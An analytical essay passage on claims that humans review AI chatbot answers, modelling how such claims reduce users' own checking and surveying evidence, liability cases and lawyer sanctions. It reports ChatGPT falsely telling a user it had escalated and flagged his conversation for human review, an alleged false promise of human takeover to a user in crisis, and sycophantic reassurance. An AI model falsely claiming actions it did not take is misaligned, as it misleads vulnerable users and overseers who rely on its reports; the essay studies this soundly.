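| | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain chatbot** | 40 | 40 |
| **Silent review** | 20 | 36 |
| **Announced review** | 27.5 | 49.5 |

With a drop of this size, reviewers have to catch more than 27 percent of errors for announced review to beat the plain chatbot.

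Silent review lets through fewer errors than announced review whenever announcing it makes users check any less, unless the reviewers are perfect. The difference shrinks as reviewers improve. In the example, announcing the review lets through 13.5 more errors per 100 if reviewers catch a tenth, and 7.5 more if they catch half. So an insurer could truthfully say that its reviewed chatbot is safer than the old one, even though announcing the review does harm.

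However, counting only errors slightly understates the benefit of the announcement, because members who don't know about the specialists keep spending time on checks that may no longer be worth it.

### Members who know how good the reviewers are

Suppose members weigh the effort of checking against the loss they would suffer from a missed error. Some errors are easy to find and others take a long search, so suppose also that the effort rises with the square of the catch rate. Catching 60 percent of errors then takes four times as much effort as catching 30 percent.

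A sensible member stops checking when the effort of checking a little more would equal the expected benefit. Under this assumption, that extra effort is proportional to the catch rate already reached. The expected benefit is proportional to the number of errors left to find, which reviewers reduce to 1 − r times its original value. Members who know r will therefore reduce their catch rate in the same proportion, so v = u(1 − r).

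If reviewers catch half of the errors, members who used to catch 60 percent will now catch 30 percent of the rest, and the share of errors getting through falls from 40 to 35 percent. If reviewers catch a tenth, members catch 54 percent of the rest, and the share getting through rises slightly, to about 41 percent. Nobody has made a mistake in either case. The weak reviewers catch fewer errors than members now miss by checking less.

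In this model, review increases the number of missed errors only if r, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is below 2 − 1/u, where u is the share the member would catch alone. Members who would catch 60 percent alone miss more errors only if the reviewer catches less than a third, and even in the worst case the share they miss rises only from 40 to about 42 percent. Members who would catch half or fewer alone never miss more errors with review. But someone who would catch 90 percent alone misses more errors with any reviewer who catches less than 89 percent. With a reviewer who catches 44 percent, this person misses 28 errors in 100 instead of 10.

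These results depend on how hard errors are to find. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an error is still undetected shrinks steadily with time. People who know the AI's error rate keep searching until the remaining risk falls to a fixed level, at which another minute of checking isn't worthwhile. A better AI therefore saves them time but leaves them with just as many errors, until it is so good that they stop checking.

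Reviewers who remove some of the errors affect a member in the same way as a better AI. In Lijo's model, members who caught 60 percent of errors before the review was introduced would check less until they reached the break-even point, catching 20 percent with the good reviewers and 56 percent with the weak ones. The number of missed errors would stay the same unless reviewers caught more than 60 percent.

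Both models assume that members know r, but they can't learn it from the insurer's line. Suppose they believe that specialists catch half of the errors, but the specialists catch only a tenth. In the first model, members cut their own catch rate to 30 percent, and 63 percent of errors get through, compared with 40 percent for the plain chatbot. In Lijo's model, 72 percent would get through. Overestimating the reviewers therefore does far more harm here than responding sensibly to weak ones.

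Lijo also finds that overestimating an AI's reliability can lose more time than underestimating it. In an example where an error takes five minutes to find on average, a person who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the later consequences of missed errors, while a person who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. An insurer unsure how good its specialists are would therefore do less harm by understating their work than by overstating it.

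Lijo tested the prediction about misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief written by another AI. When the instructions understated the writer's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When they gave the true rate, it let none through. An AI may follow stated odds more closely than a person reading a line on a website, so the result supports the model's logic more than its application to insurance customers.

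### Who pays for the missed errors

A member who misses a few more errors can still be better off. Suppose the chatbot gets one coverage question in ten wrong, and acting on a wrong answer costs the member $1,000. In the model with rising checking costs, a member who catches 60 percent of errors loses an average of $40 per question to the errors they miss. Checking takes another $30 worth of effort per question, including time spent on correct answers.

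When specialists catch a tenth of the errors and members know this, the average loss rises to $41.40 but the cost of members' effort falls to $24.30, so the total drops from $70 without review to $65.70. In this model, informed members who bear the whole loss always gain from review, however poor it is, because they could keep checking as before and would cut back only if that lowered their total. If they mistakenly believe the specialists catch half, the cost of their effort falls to $7.50 but their average loss rises to $63, and the total of $70.50 is slightly worse than with no review.

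The calculation changes when other people also bear losses. Suppose each missed error also costs the hospital $5,000 in uncollected bills, and members ignore this loss when they decide how much to check. With the weak reviewers, the hospital's expected loss rises by about $7 per question, more than the $4.30 the member gains.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion about employees. In their model, workers choose whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI, and how thoroughly to check the result. Access to AI never leaves these workers worse off by their own standards, but it can make their work less valuable to their employer, because the employer loses more from a mistake than the workers do. This can happen even if every worker is rational and knows how reliable the AI is.

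Lijo's method compares saved time with missed errors without putting a price on either. If the insurer's line saved members an average of three minutes per question and let through one extra error per 100 questions, it would be worthwhile only if each of those errors took less than 300 minutes to put right. That is easily true of a wrong answer about office hours, but probably not of one about knee surgery.

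### How many errors reviewers catch

The evidence on human oversight of algorithms has been discouraging for several years. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that oversight does not reliably prevent the harms it is meant to prevent, and that requiring it gives agencies a false sense of security.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, humans and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. When the AI is better alone, a human reviewer may therefore add nothing, or may make results worse by changing correct answers.

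The formula (1 − r)(1 − v) leaves out this last possibility. If the chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, specialists who catch half of the ten errors remove five, but they would add five new ones if they also made one in 18 of the correct answers wrong. Insurance specialists presumably know the plans better than the chatbot, which should make them less likely to make that mistake than the participants in many of these experiments.

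Reviewers may also improve if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies in the meta-analysis and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn. It also found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions turned out. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not have been the cause.

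Newer experiments have measured catch rates more directly by planting errors in AI output. The closest to the insurer example is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians each edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. Ninety percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

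Reviewers do somewhat better when they expect mistakes. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 experienced teachers review an AI's ratings of teaching videos and told them that "the assistant can be wrong". They caught 44 percent of 26 planted errors and wrongly doubted 10 percent of the sound ratings. At those rates, specialists reviewing 100 answers from a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten would question about nine correct answers and four wrong ones. However, the teachers rarely revised their own ratings, so doubts do not always lead to changes.

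Review can also be very effective. *For the record*, a survey of research on automated clinical notes, cites a study in which review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a fall of about 88 percent. That task may have been easier than checking a reply about insurance, which can read well and still be wrong, because a person who knows what was said can recognize a garbled version of it.

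If members would catch 60 percent of errors on their own, each of these catch rates gives a different break-even point:

| What people reviewed | Share of errors removed | Share members must still catch |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients | 33% | 40% |
| AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 29% |
| Speech-recognition notes | about 88% | 0% |

Even if reviewers were no better than the physicians, announced review would narrowly beat the plain chatbot after a 25 percent drop in members' catch rate. The drop would leave that rate at 45 percent, still above the 40 percent needed.

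All three figures describe errors in material that reviewers read. If the insurer's specialists read one answer in 50, r cannot exceed 2 percent, even if they catch every error in those answers. A drop in members' catch rate from 60 to 59 percent would then cancel the benefit. Specialists as good as the physicians would catch fewer than 1 percent of all errors.

### Errors that fool both readers

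Multiplying the two miss rates is reasonable only if the user is no more likely to miss an error that the reviewer missed than any other error. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner with backup hydraulic lines. All three lines passed through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident destroyed them together.

Members and reviewers can likewise miss the same errors. Suppose half of the chatbot's errors are obvious and half are subtle. Members catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 30 percent of the subtle ones, while reviewers catch 80 and 20 percent. Their overall catch rates are still 60 and 50 percent, but under silent review 29 errors in 100 get through, compared with 20 if their misses were independent. If the claim makes members catch a quarter fewer of each kind, 34 get through, compared with 27.5.

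In the extreme case, the same errors are easy or hard for both reviewers and members to catch, so the group that catches fewer finds nothing the other misses. Reviewers who catch 50 percent of errors would then add nothing to members who catch 60 percent. If announcing the review lowered the members' share to 45 percent, 50 percent of errors would get through, compared with 40 percent for the plain chatbot.

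Errors sometimes get past more than one qualified reader. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer cited cases that did not exist and the trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeals court later vacated. Peer reviewers have also missed invented references in papers accepted at leading conferences. These cases show that two readers can miss the same error, but not how often, because nobody counts the fake citations that the second reader removes.

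The reply about knee surgery leaves out the requirement for prior approval, which could be hard for both readers to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, argues that readers cannot find an omission just by reading a draft, because nothing in the text points to it, so they have to redo the research. A specialist who reads only the chat would be in the same position as the member, but one who opens the member's plan would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

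Human reviewers may not be worse at catching omissions than other errors, though. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught both at about the same rate. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at catching omissions. Eight designs scored a flawed clinical note lower than a sound version 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flawed note contained added or altered facts, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 50 percent.

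That matters if the insurer uses a second AI to decide which chats its specialists should read. The second AI could miss the same thing the chatbot left out, and the specialists would never see it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence in this way, because the amount of checking appears stable while more errors get through.

Evidence suggests that the mistakes people and AI make overlap only partly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. By majority vote, participants were right about 80.6 percent of all sentences, but only 71.3 percent of those on which an AI fact-checker was least sure. The AI's accuracy fell much further, from 87.7 to 60.5 percent. These sentences were harder for both, but people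 were more accurate than the AI on them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

Neither result compares two humans, one of whom knows insurance much better than the other. Biro's study is a little more relevant. About a third of the physicians caught each of the four planted errors, so a second physician would have had a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. The errors that specialists and members miss might overlap even less. The specialists know the rules about prior approval, but the member may be the only one who knows that the doctor has already applied for it. If each catches mainly what the other misses, review helps more than the multiplication implies.

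### Reviewers who rely on members

The insurer's specialists may also take less care because they expect members to check. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though we can't tell from the crash alone whether fewer reviewers would have caught the error.

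The model with rising checking costs can also include specialists who reduce their effort in the same way that members do. Suppose the specialists would catch half of the errors if nobody else were checking. Each side adjusts to the other until members catch 43 percent and specialists 29 percent. About 41 percent of errors then get through, compared with 35 percent if the specialists had kept up their effort and 40 percent if there had been no specialists.

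*Redundancy and Reliability* states a general condition that must hold for adding people to help a team in which everyone relaxes like this. A 1 percent increase in each person's chance of missing an error must make further monitoring more than 1 percent less burdensome. Each person then slacks only a little, because a little slacking brings enough relief.

The insurer can keep its specialists alert by testing them with known errors. It can also avoid telling them that members are expected to verify the answers, although a notice on the same page urging members to verify them would tend to reveal this expectation.

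### More questions, and riskier ones

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates this with how cautiously someone drives and how many miles they drive. Catch rates measure only care. If a claim of specialist review persuades more people to use the chatbot, total harm can rise even though each answer has become safer.

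In the example with good reviewers and a 25 percent drop in members' catch rate, 27.5 of every 100 errors get through instead of 40. Chatbot use would have to grow by about 45 percent before members acted on more wrong answers in total. With reviewers who perform like the physicians in Biro's study, 9 percent growth would be enough.

But some of those extra users would have acted on a wrong answer anyway. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten and users act on 27.5 percent of its errors, they act on a wrong answer 2.75 percent of the time. Members who switch from the phone to the chatbot are worse off if phone staff mislead callers less often than that. An insurer could estimate how many members switched by comparing chatbot use and call records from before and after it added the line.

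In the model by Huang and colleagues, a small change in how well workers can check an AI's output can move them abruptly from doing a task themselves to handing it over completely. Members might respond just as abruptly to a claim of review, phoning about an operation one month and relying entirely on the chatbot the next.

Organizations can respond like this too. Green argues that human oversight policies give government agencies cover to adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject. An insurer might limit an unreviewed chatbot to questions about office hours and claim forms, then let it answer questions about surgery once specialists are involved. The average missed error would then do more harm. A 45 percent increase in that harm would cancel the benefit of the good reviewers, as would a 45 percent increase in the number of questions. The difference in harm between a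 wasted trip to a closed office and an operation the insurer won't pay for is far larger than 45 percent.

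## False claims of human review made by AI assistants

The insurer wrote the line under its own chat window, but an AI assistant can also tell a user mid-conversation that a human reviews their chat. Nobody at the company has to approve this claim or even know about it. If no reviewer exists, nothing makes up for any care the user gives up because of the claim.

### Reports that went nowhere

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, began a conversation with ChatGPT about mathematics. Over about three weeks and more than a million words, the chatbot's replies convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). After Google's Gemini chatbot helped him break free of the delusion, Brooks confronted ChatGPT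 and asked it to report itself to OpenAI.

ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In later replies, it also falsely claimed that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole exchange and published an analysis in October 2025. He had worked at the company for four years and understood that ChatGPT couldn't report conversations. But its replies were so convincing that he contacted OpenAI to ask whether it had added this ability, and the company confirmed that it hadn't.

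One expert's doubts are anecdotal, but they suggest that people may believe a claim like this more readily than a printed notice. In the study by Reis and colleagues, a general statement that doctors review a chatbot's answers had little effect on how people rated those answers. ChatGPT's claims, by contrast, were about Brooks's own conversation and answered a direct request. They were as definite as the note under Express's articles that editors have checked that particular text.

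The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint*, filed against OpenAI on Brooks's behalf, alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and was reassured each time. Asking so often shows that he was skeptical rather than careless, but it didn't verify ChatGPT's claims, because he was asking the source he doubted. When he described the discovery to Gemini, it put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero.

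His attempt to check the reports had the same weakness. When he demanded, "Prove to me you're self reporting," ChatGPT offered as proof another message, this time naming the teams that would supposedly read the conversation. He could only have learned whether a report existed from someone outside the chat, as Adler did.

### A human who was supposed to take over

The other case is a lawsuit by Zane Shamblin's parents against OpenAI over their son's suicide in July 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2026) for the family alleges that earlier that month, when Shamblin wrote about his distress, ChatGPT responded, "i'm letting a human take over from here", described this human as someone trained to help, and told him to "hang tight".

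Shamblin asked whether ChatGPT could hand the conversation over to a human. According to the complaint, it answered that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". His parents allege that no human took over and that similar messages appeared again later in the month.

It is unclear whether the model wrote the first message or OpenAI's software inserted it. ChatGPT's explanation doesn't settle this, because a model can be wrong about where a message came from. The mostly lower-case spelling resembles the chatbot's other replies to Shamblin, which is weak evidence that the model wrote it. If OpenAI wrote it in advance, the company made a false claim, similar to the insurer's line but with no human involvement behind it. If the model wrote it, the model made it up, like the reports in Brooks's case.

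OpenAI told CNN, in a statement carried by KTVZ, that it was looking into what had happened and was still consulting mental health experts. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers both Shamblin's and Brooks's lawsuits. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

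The evidence is stronger in Brooks's case than in Shamblin's. Adler read Brooks's transcripts independently, and OpenAI confirmed that the reporting function did not exist. The account of the message to Shamblin remains an allegation by one side in a lawsuit.

### Why a chatbot promises a review

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a plausible next piece of text. Its training data presumably includes many exchanges in which a customer complains and an employee replies that the complaint has gone to the responsible team. The employee has usually taken some action, such as filling in a form, but a model can produce the same reply without taking any.

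The sentence can be true only if the company has connected the model to another program, such as one that opens a case in the support team's queue. The model then issues a command, and the program carries it out and returns a confirmation. The user sees only the reply in the chat window, which can look the same whether or not such a program exists.

The model also can't observe the company's own monitoring unless somebody gives it access. Adler explains in Wilkins's *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or access the system that flags problematic conversations to OpenAI. Yet ChatGPT told Brooks that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had also triggered the flag manually. The second claim was false, and although the first could conceivably have been true because OpenAI does have an automatic system,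 ChatGPT had no way to check.

For this reason, "lying", the word in Nolan's article, may not be quite right. A person who lies about sending a report knows they didn't send it, but a model can generate the claim without any record of what was sent, and so without the hesitation that might give a human liar away.

A tendency to agree with users probably contributed to the false claims, since someone who asks a chatbot to file a report wants to hear that it has done so. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the New York Times that the model Brooks used was excessively inclined to agree with him.

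Shamblin reportedly got a more accurate answer after asking a more open question. "Can you do that?" allows the answer to be no, while "Prove to me you're self reporting" assumes that a report is under way. Two conversations are too few to show that the wording made the difference, but researchers could easily test it.

### What the promise might replace

A user who believes a report has gone to the company has less reason to contact it directly. Brooks contacted OpenAI anyway, though the false claims may have delayed his first email. He alleges that it took several emails to reach a person, who then acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

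Such a delay may not have harmed him much, because the real support channel worked poorly. Adler found that the support team's replies were largely generic or beside the point. The team offered advice on personalization settings and did not pass the case to the staff responsible for safety. The harm from a false promise depends partly on how much the user's next step would have helped.

A promise that a human is about to take over is more worrying, because someone who expects a trained person within minutes has a sensible reason to stay in the chat instead of calling a friend or a crisis line. But Shamblin questioned the message, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that it couldn't bring in a human itself, so it is hard to say whether he ever relied on the promise.

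Neither case shows what the user would have done without the claim, for example if Brooks's chatbot had admitted that it couldn't file reports. Both cases became public because something had gone badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how many people receive a promise like this, ignore it and get help elsewhere.

Some users may assume that humans are watching even if nobody tells them so. Adler told Nolan that people know AI makes mistakes but still hope that humans are "watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". A false claim of human review would confirm that hope. The hope could also make the results of the missing experiment on oversight claims harder to interpret, because people in the group shown no such claim might already feel partly protected.

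The same thing could happen with much less at stake than in a mental health crisis. Suppose the insurer's member finds the clause about prior approval in the policy and points it out to the chatbot. The chatbot replies that it has alerted the specialists, who will arrange the approval with the doctor. The member waits for a call, but nobody at the insurer knows about the request, and the operation goes ahead without approval.

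This member was skeptical, verified the answer and caught the error. The error would count as caught in the calculations of net harm, but the member still gets the bill. A false claim of human review can therefore do harm without making anyone less vigilant, by persuading a person who has found a problem that somebody else is dealing with it. This resembles social loafing, except that the member leaves the follow-up, rather than the checking, to the specialists.

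### People who do read the chats

People at OpenAI do appear to read some conversations. In a lawsuit covered by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that the company flagged her stalker's account for weapons-related activity and deactivated it, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

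If these allegations are true, strangers were reading some users' chats, while Brooks was assured of a reader who didn't exist. But nothing in either lawsuit suggests that a chatbot can call in a human reviewer. News of real reviewers could even make a false claim of review easier to believe.

Even millions of reviewed conversations would be a small part of the total. Brooks's complaint cites OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If each user had only one conversation a week, reviewers who read ten million conversations a year would read about one in 4,000. Flagged conversations would be much more likely to be read, but users can't tell whether theirs were flagged.

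Generating a promise that a human will take over a conversation costs almost nothing, but keeping it would require far more staff than occasional review. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which comes to 1.2 million people a week. If a trained person spent 20 minutes with each of them, the company would need about 10,000 full-time staff for these conversations alone.

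Users have simpler ways to reach a human. OpenAI told Nolan that it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by directing them to professional help. A crisis line puts the user in touch with a person who doesn't work for the AI company. The user has to make the call but soon finds out whether somebody answers. A user waiting for an internal review may never learn that nobody has started one.

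If a handoff is real, waiting for it may be the right decision. A member whose case is in the specialists' queue gains little by calling to report it again. The harm comes when the assistant falsely says it has handed off the case and the member reasonably waits.

### Rules for assistants, and whether they follow them

AI companies publish documents that set out how their assistants should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) writes that the model should follow user and developer instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer response. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Model Spec's overarching goals are too broad to dictate what to do in complex situations where they conflict.

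Asking a chatbot to report a harmful conversation is reasonable, so the model had no safety reason to refuse Brooks's request, but it couldn't do what he asked. A general rule against deceiving users would forbid falsely claiming to have reported it, but a model can follow that rule reliably only if it has accurate information about its own abilities. The developer can supply some of this information by telling the model whether it can contact staff.

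AI models do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those rules, using AI models to judge the responses, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, which is similar to promising a human review that will not take place.

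Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and nobody seems to have published a study of how often 2026 assistants still claim to have alerted a human. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and it listed improvements including stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and encouragement to take breaks. None of the changes it listed addressed false claims of reporting.

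Such a study would require fairly few resources. Researchers could give each model a user complaint but no means of contacting anyone, and count how often its reply included a claim to have passed the complaint on. They could then connect a working reporting tool and compare the model's claims with the record of reports it had sent. The second test would also catch the opposite mistake, a claim that the assistant can't reach a human when it can.

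The conversations would have to be long, and some simulated users would have to demand proof. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can become less reliable in longer chats, so a model that answers correctly in the first exchange might still invent a report after several hundred.

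## Responsibility: who answers for an error after an oversight claim

A claim of human review could affect who feels responsible for an error, whom others blame, or who is legally liable, without affecting the other two. Suppose the insurer's member has the knee operation without prior approval and receives the whole bill. The member may feel foolish for not opening the policy document, friends may blame the specialist who supposedly reviewed the chatbot's reply, and a court may order the insurer to pay.

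Only the user's own sense of responsibility directly affects whether they check the answer. Blame and liability matter because they give someone a reason to be more careful next time.

### Sharing blame with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on felt responsibility and blame, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank, made up of either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

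| Mistake | Employee judged | Employee's share with AI partner | Employee's share with human partner | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances | Someone else | about 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
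| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, the employee received more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was human. When participants imagined a human partner, they shifted a little of the blame away from themselves, as people often try to do, and kept less than half of the responsibility. With an AI partner, they took about half or more.

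Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people hold a human more responsible when the partner is an AI because the human seems more autonomous. In one experiment, participants rated how free each team member was to act independently. They rated the human as freer than the AI, and those who saw a bigger gap tended to hold the human more responsible. This gap statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that an AI partner added to the human's share of responsibility. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made.

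The experiments concern imagined bank employees, not oversight claims, and the researchers did not preregister them. The sliders also let participants assign responsibility to only two parties, so they could not blame the bank for setting up the team badly, or blame the AI's developer.

If the pattern carries over, people would tend to hold a human responsible for the chatbot's error about knee surgery. With a plain chatbot, the member is the only human in the conversation, and so might feel more responsible than if an employee had given the same wrong answer by phone. The insurer's oversight claim introduces a second human, who seems to have more authority over the answer. This could shift responsibility from the member to the specialist, as critics of advertised oversight fear. However, Nyilasy and colleagues did not test teams of two humans and an AI, which they suggest for future research.

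Members might also check less without feeling any less responsible, as the Berlin operators did.

### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how badly automation had prepared them for that moment.

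The insurer's specialist could easily end up in this position, for example with 30 seconds for each reply and no access to the member's plan. Because of the line on the page, people may still ask which specialist missed the error rather than who set the 30-second limit.

The loan experiments make this more plausible, but they did not test Elish's idea directly. Participants blamed the human without learning how much control the human had, so the results leave open whether people would still do so after learning that the human was nearly powerless. The explanation based on autonomy suggests they might blame the human less in that case.

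Ben Green is more concerned about the organization that escapes blame. Drawing on a survey of 41 oversight policies, he argues that such policies give agencies cover for flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can do the same, so neither has to defend the algorithm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

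Responsibility can also shift toward users. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that many approaches to AI safety end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to users or front-line developers. They draw on the study of industrial disasters, which can happen even when every component works as specified. On this view, looking for the one person who should have caught the error about knee surgery may leave its causes in place, such as a chatbot that lacks information about which treatments need approval.

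These arguments are about how organizations behave, and an insurer's printed line is a small part of that behavior. Whether a company can escape legal responsibility this way is a separate question, and the company lost in the best-known chatbot case.

### A refund from Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced rate, but the airline refused the refund.

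In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all of these points and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

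Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but did not explain why customers should have to "double-check" one part of its website against another.

The insurer's member is in much the same position, with the right answer two clicks away. Moffatt won without a line about specialist review, though one would have strengthened the case for reasonable reliance.

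A claim of human review might matter more today. Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few customers had heard that AI systems invent facts. A company could now argue that relying on a chatbot without checking is unreasonable because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That argument is much harder to make if the company's own website says that specialists review the answers.

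In a negligence case, the oversight claim could help either side. *Moffatt* requires only reasonable care, so an insurer with competent reviewers could present their work as evidence of care, even though they missed this error. If nobody reviewed the answers, the claim would be a second misleading statement.

The tribunal's reasoning also seems to cover promises that the chatbot makes up. If the insurer's chatbot falsely tells a member that it has alerted the specialists, the insurer would probably be as responsible for that statement as for a wrong answer about coverage.

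*Moffatt* is only one small case, however, and does not bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so the decision does not show how a well-drafted disclaimer would fare. Winning a claim is also much worse than getting a correct answer in the first place. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about a fairly small sum. A member with a surgical bill would have far more at stake, and would probably have to show that they would have sought approval if the chatbot had mentioned it.

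### Five signatures on one brief

Courts have been much less forgiving of lawyers who rely on AI. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer Sandeep Seth used ChatGPT to find supporting case law and put some of its citations and quotations into a brief without checking them. Some were invented. According to the legal journalist Thyagarajan, Judge Julie Robinson held in February 2026 that all five lawyers who signed the brief had violated Rule 11, which requires US lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign.

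Judge Robinson fined Seth $5,000 and two colleagues $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). The judge admonished the most junior lawyer but did not fine him. SC Lawyers Weekly reports that his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check the substance of Seth's work. His position resembles a moral crumple zone, though a mild one, since the judge recognized this and punished the senior lawyers more.

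Five signatures on a brief suggest to a reader that several people have checked it. Each of these five signers might have left the checking to the others, as in social loafing, or the colleagues may have trusted Seth.

A statement by OpenAI that humans review ChatGPT's answers would probably not have protected Seth, because Rule 11 places the duty to check on whoever signs. A Pennsylvania case is a rough test of whether a reassuring source excuses an error. Mealey's' *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a lawyer there filed a motion with eight fake citations from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The tool's reputation did not prevent the sanction. A false claim of human review might lead a judge to reduce the penalty, or give the lawyer grounds to sue the tool's maker, but the lawyer would still have had a duty to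 check.

Ignorance has not worked as an excuse either. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal that contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had made up. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that Aarons had expected "a bulletproof summary" and that one justice asked him whether he watched the news.

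An oversight claim can therefore hurt the professionals who rely on it. A lawyer who checks fewer of a research tool's citations after reading that experts verify them is more likely to file a fake one and just as liable for it. Liability alone doesn't make everyone check. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026. We can't tell how common the failure is without knowing how many lawyers used AI and did check.

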